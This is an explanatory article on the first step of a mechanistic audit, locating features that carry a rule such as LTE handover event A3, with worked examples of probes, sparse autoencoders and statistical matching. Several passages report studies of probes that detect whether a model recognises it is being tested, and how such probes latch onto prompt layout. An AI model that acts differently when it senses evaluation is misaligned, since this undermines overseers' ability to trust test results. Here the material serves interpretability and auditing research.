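# Finding the internal features that carry a rule inside a neural network, as the first step of a mechanistic audit

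## What a mechanistic audit is and what its first step must find

A mechanistic audit inspects the inside of a neural network to find out whether the network's decisions rest on a stated rule. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. The rule, or protocol, might be a telecom standard, a clinical guideline or a company's usage policy. Ordinary testing compares the network's answers with the right ones. An auditor also looks at the numbers the network computes on the way to each answer, using methods from mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) proposed such an audit for mobile phone networks and tried it on a small language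 model that answers questions about signalling in LTE, the 4G standard.

In a phone network, a handover moves a phone's connection from its serving cell to a neighbouring cell. Under the standard, a handover is worth considering only when the neighbour's signal is stronger than the serving cell's by a required margin. Suppose two models have learned to make this decision from recorded drives. Model A compares the two signals and applies the margin. Model B uses only the serving signal and hands over whenever it falls below −110 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger). In the recorded drives, phones changed cells only at the edge of coverage, where the serving signal was weak and the neighbour's was strong, so both models get the same score.

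Further tests on the same roads will not help, because the two models agree on every input those roads produce. They disagree when conditions change, for instance when the operator puts up a new mast close to an old one. With the serving cell at −85, the neighbour at −78 and a margin of 3, Model A hands the phone over and Model B does not. With the serving cell at −115 and the neighbour at −118, Model A keeps the phone on the serving cell, but Model B moves it to the weaker neighbour.

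In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained four small networks to screen radiotherapy planning requests against four rules. In the training data, every request that broke the rule on jawbone dose also broke a cap on the highest dose. The trained networks caught none of the test requests that broke only the jawbone rule, though they got every other family of test requests right. Testing them on cases like the training cases would not have revealed this failure.

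Output testing can sometimes tell such models apart, although Jiang and colleagues write that it cannot. Nusrat and Nusrat also wrote the four rules as code and ran 21 radiotherapy networks on about 400,000 requests spread across the whole range of inputs. Each flawed network made at least 354 errors and each healthy one at most 3, and the whole run took 0.4 seconds. When the input is eight numbers and the rule fits in a short program, this kind of testing detects a flaw better than looking inside the network.

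A language model's input is text, though, and nobody can spread tests evenly over all possible text. If Models A and B agreed on every input that could ever arrive, an operator would have little reason to care which one was running. Their internals matter because they provide evidence about how the models behave on untested inputs. Internal evidence can also distinguish networks when behavioural tests can't, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They built two tiny networks whose outputs, read at a fixed delay, have identical statistics for every input, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

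### The three steps

The audit that Jiang and colleagues set out runs as follows.

1. Locate the features that carry the rule's concepts. A feature is a component of the network's internal numbers that the auditor treats as one unit of meaning. For a concept such as "the neighbour is stronger by the required margin", the auditor runs many scenarios through the model and keeps the features that are strongly active when the condition holds and weak when it fails. These are the concept's aligned features.
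2. Verify that decisions depend on them. The auditor removes the aligned features from the computation and measures the damage. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features should do much less harm, and decisions that the concept does not govern should suffer much less than those it does.
3. Check each decision in operation. A monitor reads the aligned features while the model works, and compares them with the conditions that actually hold and with the decision that comes out.

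A model receives its certificate after the verification step if every concept relevant to its decisions has at least one aligned feature and the removals pass both comparisons. The live check then sorts the model's decisions. A decision is normal if the condition holds, its features are active and the decision agrees with them. If the condition holds but its features are inactive, Jiang and colleagues call the decision a shortcut, even when it is correct. If the features are active but the decision goes against them, they call it a routing failure.

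Formally, locating a feature does not include proving that it matters. In practice, the list of located features is worth having only with that proof, because a feature can correlate with a concept without affecting any decision. Model B would give an auditor two false leads. Its internal numbers may include a comparison of the two cells that no later calculation uses, so removing it would change nothing. They will also include a feature for "the serving signal is weak", which rises whenever the rule's condition holds in the recorded drives. Removing that feature would severely disrupt the handover decisions, and only scenarios in which the weak signal or the rule's condition occurs without the other would show that the feature carries the wrong concept.

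A pattern inside a network can correlate strongly with a piece of information yet barely affect the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted formulas to predict a person's birth year from the internal numbers of Llama-2-7B, an open language model. Changing the pattern picked out by the best-fitting formula hardly changed the model's own answer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat such a correlation as a hypothesis about where to look, which an intervention must still confirm.

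The live check depends on a correct list because it works by reading the listed features. If one of them plays no part in the decision, the check will pass decisions that ignored the rule and flag decisions that followed it by another route. Verification can remove a wrong feature from the list, but it cannot add one that the search missed. In the LTE case, the handover features passed verification, since removing them from the network cut accuracy on handover tasks from 96% to 0%.

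### What there is to search

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which it revises in stages called layers. The list at one layer and one token position, for one input, is called an activation. Each slot in the list is called a neuron, though some researchers use that word only for slots in one particular part of each layer.

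In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. If *h* stands for the list at some position, then

*h* after the layer = *h* before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an early layer's output stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it, so the same concept may appear at many depths. Jiang and colleagues searched the residual stream of their LTE model at eight layers.

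Looking for a single neuron that stands for each concept mostly fails. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers who examined single neurons kept finding ones that respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream treats its individual slots as special, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many slots.

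To read a concept along a direction, we take the dot product of the model's activations and the direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers slot by slot and adding up the results. For example, in an imaginary model with only two slots, the direction (0.6, 0.8) could represent "the neighbour is stronger by the margin", and we could count the concept as present when the dot product exceeds 1.

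- The activation (2, 1) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the concept is present.
- The activation (2.5, −1.5) gives 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.3, so it is absent.

Someone watching the first neuron alone would have drawn the opposite conclusion, since that neuron is higher in the second case.

Suppose the same model also uses the direction (1, 0) for "the serving signal is weak" and (0, 1) for "the phone is moving fast". It now represents three concepts in two dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. An input in which only the serving signal is weak, at strength 2, produces the activation (2, 0). The reading along (0.6, 0.8) is then 1.2, which is over the threshold even though the neighbour is not stronger.

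This sharing of space is called superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer of dimension *n* representing many more than *n* features linearly, as directions. Interference is severe in the two-slot model because it has only two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7B, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so a concept at strength 2 changes the reading of another by only about 0.03. A million random directions in that space will almost certainly all lie within about seven degrees of perpendicular to one another. Concepts that rarely occur together can share space with even less interference.

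In 100 dimensions, at most 113 directions can all lie at 88 to 92 degrees to each other. This limit follows from the Welch bound, a theorem on how nearly perpendicular a set of directions can be. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a mistaken estimate that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 such directions. Room for so many directions comes from having thousands of dimensions and tolerating a few degrees more overlap.

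How much of that room real models use is less certain than the geometry. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have far fewer dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the losses of real language models shrink with width as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and the tools that extract features can return interpretable ones where there is no superposition. Either way, an auditor is usually looking for a direction, there may be vastly more candidate directions than neurons, and a reading along one of them can pick up traces of its neighbours.

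### What the first step has to deliver

The search produces a record with an entry for every concept in the rule. Each entry lists the features found for that concept, along with each feature's layer, token position, score and threshold. The layer and position specify where to remove the feature. The score measures how well the feature's activity separates scenarios in which the concept holds from those in which it fails, preferably on scenarios not used in the search. The threshold is the level above which the feature counts as active, and the live check cannot run without it. In an invented example, the entry for the concept "neighbour stronger by the margin" might list direction 3,071 at layer 12, on the last token. This direction separates 94% of fresh scenarios correctly and counts as active above 1.0.

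The record must also name the concepts for which the search found no feature. In the LTE case, these were three of 15, all describing the setting in which a phone was operating. Jiang and colleagues treat a decision as auditable only if its governing concept has an aligned feature, so the audit cannot cover decisions governed by these concepts. An entry of "none found" could mean that the model lacks the concept or that it stores the concept in a form this search cannot detect.

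An auditor also cannot reuse one model's record for another. A study by He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one small language model that differed only in their random starting point. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and all ten runs were between 91 and 99% accurate. In two runs, a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) was enough to carry the answer. Four runs took two heads, three took three, and the smallest sufficient set found in the remaining run had five. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the auditor repeat the first two steps whenever the model changes.

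Researchers disagree about how to draw up such a record. Some break activations down into a large dictionary of features without reference to the rule, then look for entries that match it. Jiang and colleagues do this with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Others start with the rule, label many inputs by whether they satisfy it, and train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the label from activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe the first approach as finding roles for given components and the second as finding components for given roles. A third group thinks the search itself should proceed by intervention, altering internal parts and keeping those whose alteration changes the decision. These groups disagree on four questions: whether the model uses a concept that an auditor can read from its activations; whether the units a search returns belong to the model or are products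 of the tool; what an auditor has proved when removing or swapping a feature changes a decision; and whether a search for the rule's concepts can also reveal what a model relies on instead.

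## Turning a written rule into labels for the search

To search a model's activations for a rule's concepts, an auditor needs many scenarios labelled by whether each concept holds. When the rule is a condition on numbers, a short program, which Jiang and colleagues call a detector, can supply the labels. Their example is event A3 of the LTE standard, from clause 5.5.4.4 of *TS 36.331 V13.14.0* (2019) by 3GPP, the consortium that writes the standards for mobile networks. When event A3 occurs, the phone sends the network a measurement report, and the network decides whether to hand the phone over.

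### From clause to detector

The entering condition for event A3 is

Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

- Mn is the measured signal of the neighbouring cell, and Mp is that of the phone's primary serving cell. Both are in dBm when the phone measures received power.
- Ofn and Ofp are offsets for the frequencies that the two cells use.
- Ocn and Ocp are offsets for the individual cells, and are zero unless the operator configures them.
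- Hys is the hysteresis, a margin that keeps brief fluctuations from triggering the event.
- Off is the event offset, a further margin for this event.

All the offsets and the hysteresis are in dB. As a program, the condition takes a few lines:

```
def a3_condition(s):
    neighbour = s.Mn + s.Ofn + s.Ocn - s.Hys
    serving   = s.Mp + s.Ofp + s.Ocp + s.Off
    return neighbour > serving
```

Suppose the serving cell measures −95 dBm, the hysteresis is 1, the event offset is 2 and all other offsets are zero. The right-hand side is then −95 + 2 = −93.

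- With a neighbour at −91, the left-hand side is −92, so the condition holds.
- With a neighbour at −93, the left-hand side is −94, so the condition fails, even though the neighbour is 2 dB stronger than the serving cell.

Under these settings, the neighbour must lead by more than 3 dB. The rule differs from the simpler concept "neighbour stronger" only when the lead is above 0 and no more than 3 dB. If the scenarios spread the lead evenly from −20 to +20 dB, only 7.5% of them fall in that band, so a feature for "neighbour stronger" would match the A3 labels 92.5% of the time.

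Logs also use their own units. According to sqimway's *LTE measurement report triggering*, the A3 offset field runs from −30 to 30, representing −15 to +15 dB, so a logged 4 means 2 dB. A detector that treated that value as 4 dB would require a lead of more than 5 dB and wrongly label the neighbour at −91 as failing.

Jiang and colleagues collect their detectors in a versioned predicate library, which they suggest operators and regulators could ratify. An auditor can then trace each label to a clause of the standard. Their library for the LTE model has separate entries for "neighbour stronger" and for event A3, but a search can tell the two apart only if some scenarios satisfy one and not the other.

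### Designing the scenarios

In the set with the 92.5% match, the detector labelled every case correctly, so the problem is the choice of scenarios. A better set contains matched pairs that differ only in the value that decides the condition, such as the neighbours at −91 and −93. Putting many cases near the boundary also helps. If the leads run evenly from 0 to 6 dB, the neighbour is stronger in almost every case, and "neighbour stronger" matches the labels only half the time.

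A fixed margin leaves a loophole. Imagine a feature whose activity simply rises with the neighbour's lead. An auditor who picks the threshold that best fits the labels will set it at the level corresponding to 3 dB, and the feature will then match the labels perfectly. The model may have no representation of the margin at all, because the auditor's threshold has supplied it. To close the loophole, the auditor has to vary the offsets as well as the signals. In these invented scenarios the serving cell is at −95 and the hysteresis is 1:

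| Neighbour (dBm) | Event offset (dB) | Neighbour's lead (dB) | Neighbour stronger? | A3 condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −91 | 2 | 4 | yes | holds |
| −93 | 2 | 2 | yes | fails |
| −93 | 0 | 2 | yes | holds |
| −97 | 2 | −2 | no | fails |
| −97 | −4 | −2 | no | holds |

The two scenarios with a neighbour at −93 have identical signals but opposite labels, so no threshold on the neighbour's lead can fit both. In the last row, a negative offset lets a weaker neighbour meet the condition. Repeating all five rows with the serving cell at −75 and at −115 would also distinguish the rule from "the serving signal is weak".

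Labels can also correlate with the layout of the text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts, taken from benchmarks with rigid templates, from ordinary free-form user requests. The benchmark prompts were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova matched the two groups for length, but the probe still learned the layout. It classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after Devbunova rewrote them as benchmark-style questions, and it classified no test prompts in conversational form as tests.

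Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout. On held-back prompts from the same four groups, its error rate on the rewritten requests was 7.2%, and it correctly classified every conversational test prompt. But it classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, which are also tests, as ordinary requests. Balancing the layout had removed one misleading cue without producing a probe that detects tests in general. In an LTE set, the cues to balance would include the prompt's length, the number of cells it lists and their order.

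Even a balanced set can produce results that hold for only one wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) wrapped identical task text in 36 pairs of framings, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. For each pair, Noël computed the direction separating the two sets of activations. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of about 0.37.

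Adding more tasks could not close that gap, since a single task already gave almost the same direction as the full set. An auditor who puts thousands of LTE scenarios into one template might likewise find a direction that represents the template. The effect may well be smaller for A3, because that concept is expressed in numbers, whereas the concept in Noël's prompts was expressed in the framing itself. Still, the auditor should keep some templates out of the search and score the features on those. The auditor should also hold out some ranges of values, for example by searching with serving signals from −110 to −90 and scoring with signals from −89 to −75.

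### When the prompt gives the label away

A signalling log often records events alongside measurements, so a prompt built from it might include the line "event: A3". A feature that responds to the characters "A3" would match the detector perfectly without comparing any signals. If the model uses that line to answer, removing the feature would not reveal that it doesn't compare signals, as with Model B's feature for a weak serving signal.

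The detectors in the LTE audit use signal values, event flags and scenario labels recorded with each task. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the model's prompts also contained the flags and labels. An aligned A3 feature could therefore represent either the comparison of signal values or a flag printed in the prompt.

An auditor can test whether a feature carries the comparison or the flag by deleting the flag, and then by making it contradict the numbers. In the worked example, the contradictory flag would be "event: A3" when the neighbour is at −93 and "no event" when it is at −91. A feature that carries the comparison will then be active only at −91, and one that carries the flag only at −93.

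Matched pairs can leak labels in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents a task as ordinary help and the other as a test, for instance by referring explicitly to a benchmark. A feature for words such as "benchmark" and "test" could therefore separate many of the pairs, although the paper concludes that its probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features.

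A model that relies on the flag may be following the procedure correctly, because in a live network the phone itself evaluates event A3 and reports it. The library then needs separate detectors for "the phone reported A3" and "the neighbour leads by the margin", and the auditor has to decide which one the decision should depend on.

### Rules that depend on earlier messages

Whether the A3 condition holds now depends only on current values. Whether event A3 is active depends on the past as well. Under a later release of the standard, which itecspec's *5.5 Measurements* reproduces, the condition must hold for every filtered measurement during a set period, the time to trigger. The phone then keeps the neighbour on a list of triggered cells until a separate leaving condition has held for the same period:

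Mn + Ofn + Ocn + Hys < Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

With the settings of the worked example, the event starts after the neighbour stays above −92 for long enough, and ends only after it stays below −94. A neighbour at −93 can therefore be on the list or off it, depending on earlier measurements, so a detector that uses data from a single moment cannot label it.

Such a detector needs a state machine, which consists of a set of states, a starting state and the transitions between states. For event A3 the states could be "not triggered", "waiting" and "triggered". The detector replays the measurements in order and labels each moment with the current state. Jiang and colleagues name two procedures that need this kind of detector, conditional handover and dual connectivity. In conditional handover, the phone receives its instructions in advance and carries them out once a condition holds. In dual connectivity,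 the phone uses two base stations at once.

3GPP publishes its procedures as prose, so somebody has to extract the state machines. *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecGPT, a tool that splits a specification into sections, has five language models list the states and transitions in each, and combines their answers by majority vote. Experts spent more than 210 hours drawing up reference machines for three 5G protocols. The researchers scored the transitions by F1, which combines the share of extracted transitions that are correct with the share of true transitions that the tool found.

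SpecGPT reached 91.14% on NAS, the protocol between the phone and the core network, 87.80% on PFCP and 69.31% on NGAP. Asking the models directly for a state machine, without SpecGPT's sections and detailed instructions, gave only 14.87%. Even on NAS, about one in 12 extracted transitions was wrong, and SpecGPT missed about one in ten of the transitions it should have found.

The scoring was also lenient for an audit. A transition counted as correct if its states matched the experts' version exactly and the wording of its condition and action overlapped enough with theirs. The scoring measured overlap much as SpecGPT's voting step does, with a formula that divides by the length of the shorter passage. An extracted condition that kept only one side of an "and" could therefore pass, although a detector built on it would give wrong labels. SpecGPT also returns conditions as quoted text, so a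 programmer must still turn them into code.

Results elsewhere are worse. *Drishti* (2026) describes a benchmark of 14 protocols on which the best of nine models reached an F1 of 0.72 for states but no more than 0.38 for transitions. Experts consulted for *CellSecInspector* (2025) judged that state machines from two earlier extraction tools modeled mobile network functions poorly. Jiang and colleagues therefore want somebody to check every extracted predicate against its clause before it enters the library.

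Once a state machine has passed that check, ordinary code should run it. *RFCLLM* (2026) found that language models have trouble following multi-step paths through a state machine even when they are given the correct one.

### Rules in ordinary language

Few clinical guidelines or usage policies can be written as inequalities or state machines. When a rule calls for judgement, the detector is a grading procedure in which people or language models read each case and decide whether the concept holds. Disagreement among these graders limits how well any feature can score.

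In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three language models grade responses from OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Each grader had the full text of OpenAI's model spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Any two graders agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles.

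Suppose, as a simplification, that two graders answer a yes-or-no question, agree 70% of the time, and make independent errors at the same rate. If they do better than chance, each is right about 82% of the time. A feature that carried the concept perfectly would then match one grader's labels only about 82% of the time. Using the majority vote of three such graders would raise this to about 91%.

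Voting helps less when errors have a common source. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts worked from different clinical frameworks and disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. A majority vote among them would mostly reflect which framework more of them used.

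Better graders would remove only some of the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders. In the more reliable studies, the models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts on which the other human coders disagreed. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the texts or in the coding instructions. An auditor can run the search on cases where graders agree and report the score on disputed cases separately.

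Clearer instructions help make labels consistent. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) traced repeated disagreement to items with conditional phrasing, unclear scope or broad criteria, and used these findings to revise the checklist. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had language models grade the severity of test items for AI-written clinical notes. Two graders from different model families reached a kappa of 0.662 with a written rubric and worked examples, compared with 0.177 for two graders from the same family without a rubric. The rubric also made both graders more severe. An auditor who adopts such a rubric gets more consistent labels, but then searches for the concept as the rubric defines it.

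Agreement also differs between concepts, so it should be recorded separately for each one. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), human graders reached a kappa of 0.81 on adherence to guidelines but 0.53 on content detection. Kappa can mislead when almost every case complies. If two graders each pass 95% of responses at random, they agree 90.5% of the time and their kappa is 0. *SpecEval* (2025) attributes its low kappas for human graders to this kind of imbalance. A scenario set with similar numbers of compliant and non-compliant cases avoids the problem.

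### What the library leaves out

An audit can check only the concepts that its detectors express. The library for the LTE model covers 15 concepts, including only one of the standard's measurement events, A3. Event A5 occurs when the serving cell falls below one threshold and a neighbour rises above another, so a programmer could write a detector for it in a few lines. Without that detector, the audit has no A5 features to read when a model bases a handover on that event. A detector for conditional handover would need a state machine and take far more work.

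A library also goes out of date. Zhang, Feng and colleagues note that 3GPP typically updates its specifications five or six times a year. When they ran SpecGPT on an older release of NAS, it found about 20% fewer transitions than in the newer one, although the number of states hardly changed. Detectors written for the older release would not label the added transitions.

A concept without a detector is never searched for, so it will not appear in the record even as "none found". The record should therefore list the clauses that have no detector, separately from the concepts for which the search failed.

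## The case for decomposing activations first and matching features to the rule

Once the detectors have labelled a set of scenarios, an auditor needs something inside the model to compare with the labels. Jiang and colleagues first learn a dictionary of features without looking at the labels, then match it to the rule. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as inverting probing. A probe starts from a property someone has named, but nobody can assume they can name in advance everything a model represents and uses.

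The order matters because a search that uses the labels can find a pattern that fits them by chance. Qwen3-0.6B, the small language model in the LTE audit, has activations 1,024 numbers wide. A probe that weighs that many numbers can almost always split 1,000 scenarios perfectly into "holds" and "fails", even if someone assigned the labels by coin toss. A dictionary learned beforehand can't adjust to the labels, because its features are already fixed. If an auditor compared 300 of those features with coin-toss labels for the same 1,000 scenarios, even the best feature would typically be more active in a random "holds" scenario than in a random "fails" scenario only about 55% of the time. Scoring the probe on fresh scenarios would also expose the coin-toss fit, so the dictionary's advantage is greatest when labelled scenarios are scarce. Neither method can separate the rule from a cue that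 accompanies it in every scenario.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, adds that learning a dictionary takes a lot of compute but happens only once. The dictionary yields millions of features, and finding the ones relevant to a new concept usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. An auditor who later added event A5 to the LTE library would write a detector for it and repeat the matching, without training anything again.

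The same work argues that a dictionary can reveal abstractions nobody thought to look for. In its example, researchers studying Othello-GPT, a model that predicts Othello moves, first assumed it had features such as "black has a piece here". The model instead represented the board in terms of features such as "the player to move has a piece here". Dictionary learning would have avoided the mistaken assumption. By contrast, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a dictionary built from labelled attributes covers only the attributes somebody supplied.

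Some direct evidence also favors dictionary features over probes. For a few concepts, the Claude researchers computed a simple probe direction from the same examples they had used to find a feature, by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where the dictionary feature succeeded. But each probe was computed from only a handful of examples. An auditor with a detector can label thousands of scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence about the probes an auditor would train.

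### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for learning the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. SAEs rely on the assumption that a model handles many concepts overall but only a few in any one piece of text.

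The LTE audit used a TopK sparse autoencoder, a type that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. For an activation *x*, TopK works as follows.

1. The encoder subtracts an offset *b* and takes the dot product of the result with one direction for each dictionary entry. This gives every entry a score.
2. The TopK step keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
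3. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that entry's output direction, adds up the results and puts the offset back. The total, *x̂*, is the reconstruction.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

If *E* holds the encoder's directions and *D* the decoder's, then

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* until the average loss over many activations is small. No label enters at any point.

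Take the imaginary two-slot model again, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) for "the neighbour is stronger by the margin", (1, 0) for "the serving signal is weak" and (0, 1) for "the phone is moving fast". Let the dictionary contain exactly these three entries, with the same directions in the encoder and decoder, no offset and *K* = 1. For the activation (1.3, 1.6):

- The scores are 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06, then 1.3 and 1.6.
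- TopK keeps the 2.06 and zeroes the others.
- The reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648).
- The loss is 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064.

Without the first entry, the dictionary's best reconstruction would be 1.6 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.6), with a loss of 1.69. If such activations are common, training will push some entry towards (0.6, 0.8), because that reduces the loss. The entry gets a name only when somebody compares its activity with a detector's labels.

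The TopK step can also remove interference. For the activation (2, 0), which earlier gave a false reading of "neighbour stronger", the autoencoder scores the three entries 1.2, 2 and 0. It keeps only the 2, which removes the false reading and reconstructs the activation exactly. But when a weak serving signal and a fast phone are both present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1), and "neighbour stronger" gets the highest score, 1.4. The autoencoder selects it, and the loss is only 0.04 even though that concept is absent. Such errors are one reason researchers doubt that an autoencoder's entries are the model's own units.

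A TopK autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring entries, so whether one entry is active depends on the scores of all the others. For the live check, Jiang and colleagues propose computing only the listed features while the model runs, but those scores alone don't determine which features are active. A monitor would have to compute every entry's score, or replace the selection with a fixed threshold for each feature and recalibrate.

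The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used a penalty on total activity in their loss instead of fixing the number of active entries. The penalty makes most scores zero, but it also shrinks the scores that remain, which TopK avoids.

Both kinds suffer from dead features, which *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as dictionary entries that do not activate on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries were dead when they took no countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead entries. A dictionary can therefore offer far fewer candidates than it has entries.

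### Matching features to a concept

Once the auditor has a dictionary, they run the labelled scenarios through the model and record each feature's activity. Suppose a feature has activities of 2.1, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.4 in four scenarios where the A3 condition holds, and 0, 0.3, 1.1 and 0 in four where it fails.

An effect size measures the match as the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Here the averages are 1.8 and 0.35 and the spread is about 0.59, so the effect size is about 2.5. Another measure is the AUROC, the probability that the feature is more active in a random scenario where the condition holds than in a random one where it fails. Of the 16 possible pairs, 15 are in the right order (the exception is 0.9 against 1.1), so the AUROC is 0.94. A feature unrelated to the condition would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

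Gao and colleagues used a related method on 61 labelled tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every dictionary entry and kept the best classifier. With GPT-4, the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, even though it was trained without the labels. This is good evidence for decomposing first, because learning to reconstruct activations brought the entries closer to concepts people had chosen independently. Gao and colleagues caution that the measure depends on people knowing which features are natural.

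Keeping the best of many candidates makes chance matches more likely. The LTE search compared about 300 active features with 15 concepts, which makes about 4,500 tests. Even if no feature were related to any concept, testing at the 5% level would produce about 225 matches.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 4,500 tests, a match counts only if a difference that large would occur by luck less than about once in 90,000 tests, and the chance of any false match is at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. It sorts the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by luck, and accepts the first *k*, where *k* is the last rank at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* / 4,500.

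Both corrections assume that the scenarios are independent. Signalling logs violate this assumption because neighbouring measurements from the same drive resemble each other. The auditor should therefore keep each drive entirely inside or outside the search set. An auditor can also shuffle the labels between drives and repeat the whole search. The number of matches found after shuffling estimates how many of the original matches are due to chance.

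A match can be weak even when it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 scenarios on each side, a feature needs an AUROC of only about 0.58 to pass even the Bonferroni threshold. A search should therefore also set a minimum strength for matches.

A dictionary may also split one concept across several features. Suppose A3 holds in 100 scenarios, 50 with weak signals and 50 with strong ones, and that one feature fires in exactly the first 50 and another in exactly the second 50. Each feature alone has an F1 of 0.67, but counting A3 as present when either fires gives an F1 of 1. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built a procedure for finding such groups and tested it on image models. It picks the feature that best matches the labels, sets aside the cases that feature accounts for, and repeats on the remaining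 cases until another feature no longer improves the F1.

Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries score better simply because they contain more candidates, so they subtracted the score an untrained autoencoder gets with the same procedure. They then checked the matches on pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, like the matched pairs of LTE scenarios. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this check even though their matching scores were higher, which suggests that some of the extra matches came from cues that merely accompany the attribute.

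### The board-game precedent

Matching dictionary features to programmed conditions predates the telecom audit. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* with two small models, one trained on Othello transcripts and one on chess transcripts. The transcripts list only the moves, so each model has to infer the position. A short program can compute the true position from the moves, which makes a board game a convenient substitute for a written standard.

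The researchers wrote a true-or-false test for each piece type on each square, 768 tests for chess and 128 for Othello, and trained more than 500 autoencoders on each model. They measured two things. Coverage takes the single best feature for each test and averages the F1 scores. Board reconstruction allows features to work together. It uses every feature that is right at least 95% of the time when it signals a property, and counts the property as present if any of them fires. The researchers chose these features on 1,000 games and scored them on another 1,000. These were the best results:

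| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the first two rows supports the method because it indicates that the features matching the board come mostly from what the model learned. The baseline is still well above zero for Othello coverage. A feature can get a substantial F1 score on a common property without carrying any information about it. For example, a feature that is always on scores 0.33 for a property that holds a fifth of the time. A matching score therefore means little without such a baseline.

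In the trained models, the autoencoders scored far higher on reconstruction than on coverage. Much of the board was present in the dictionary but spread over specialised features, so a search for one feature per square would have missed it. The probes scored higher than the autoencoders on both measures, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries did not capture everything the model represents.

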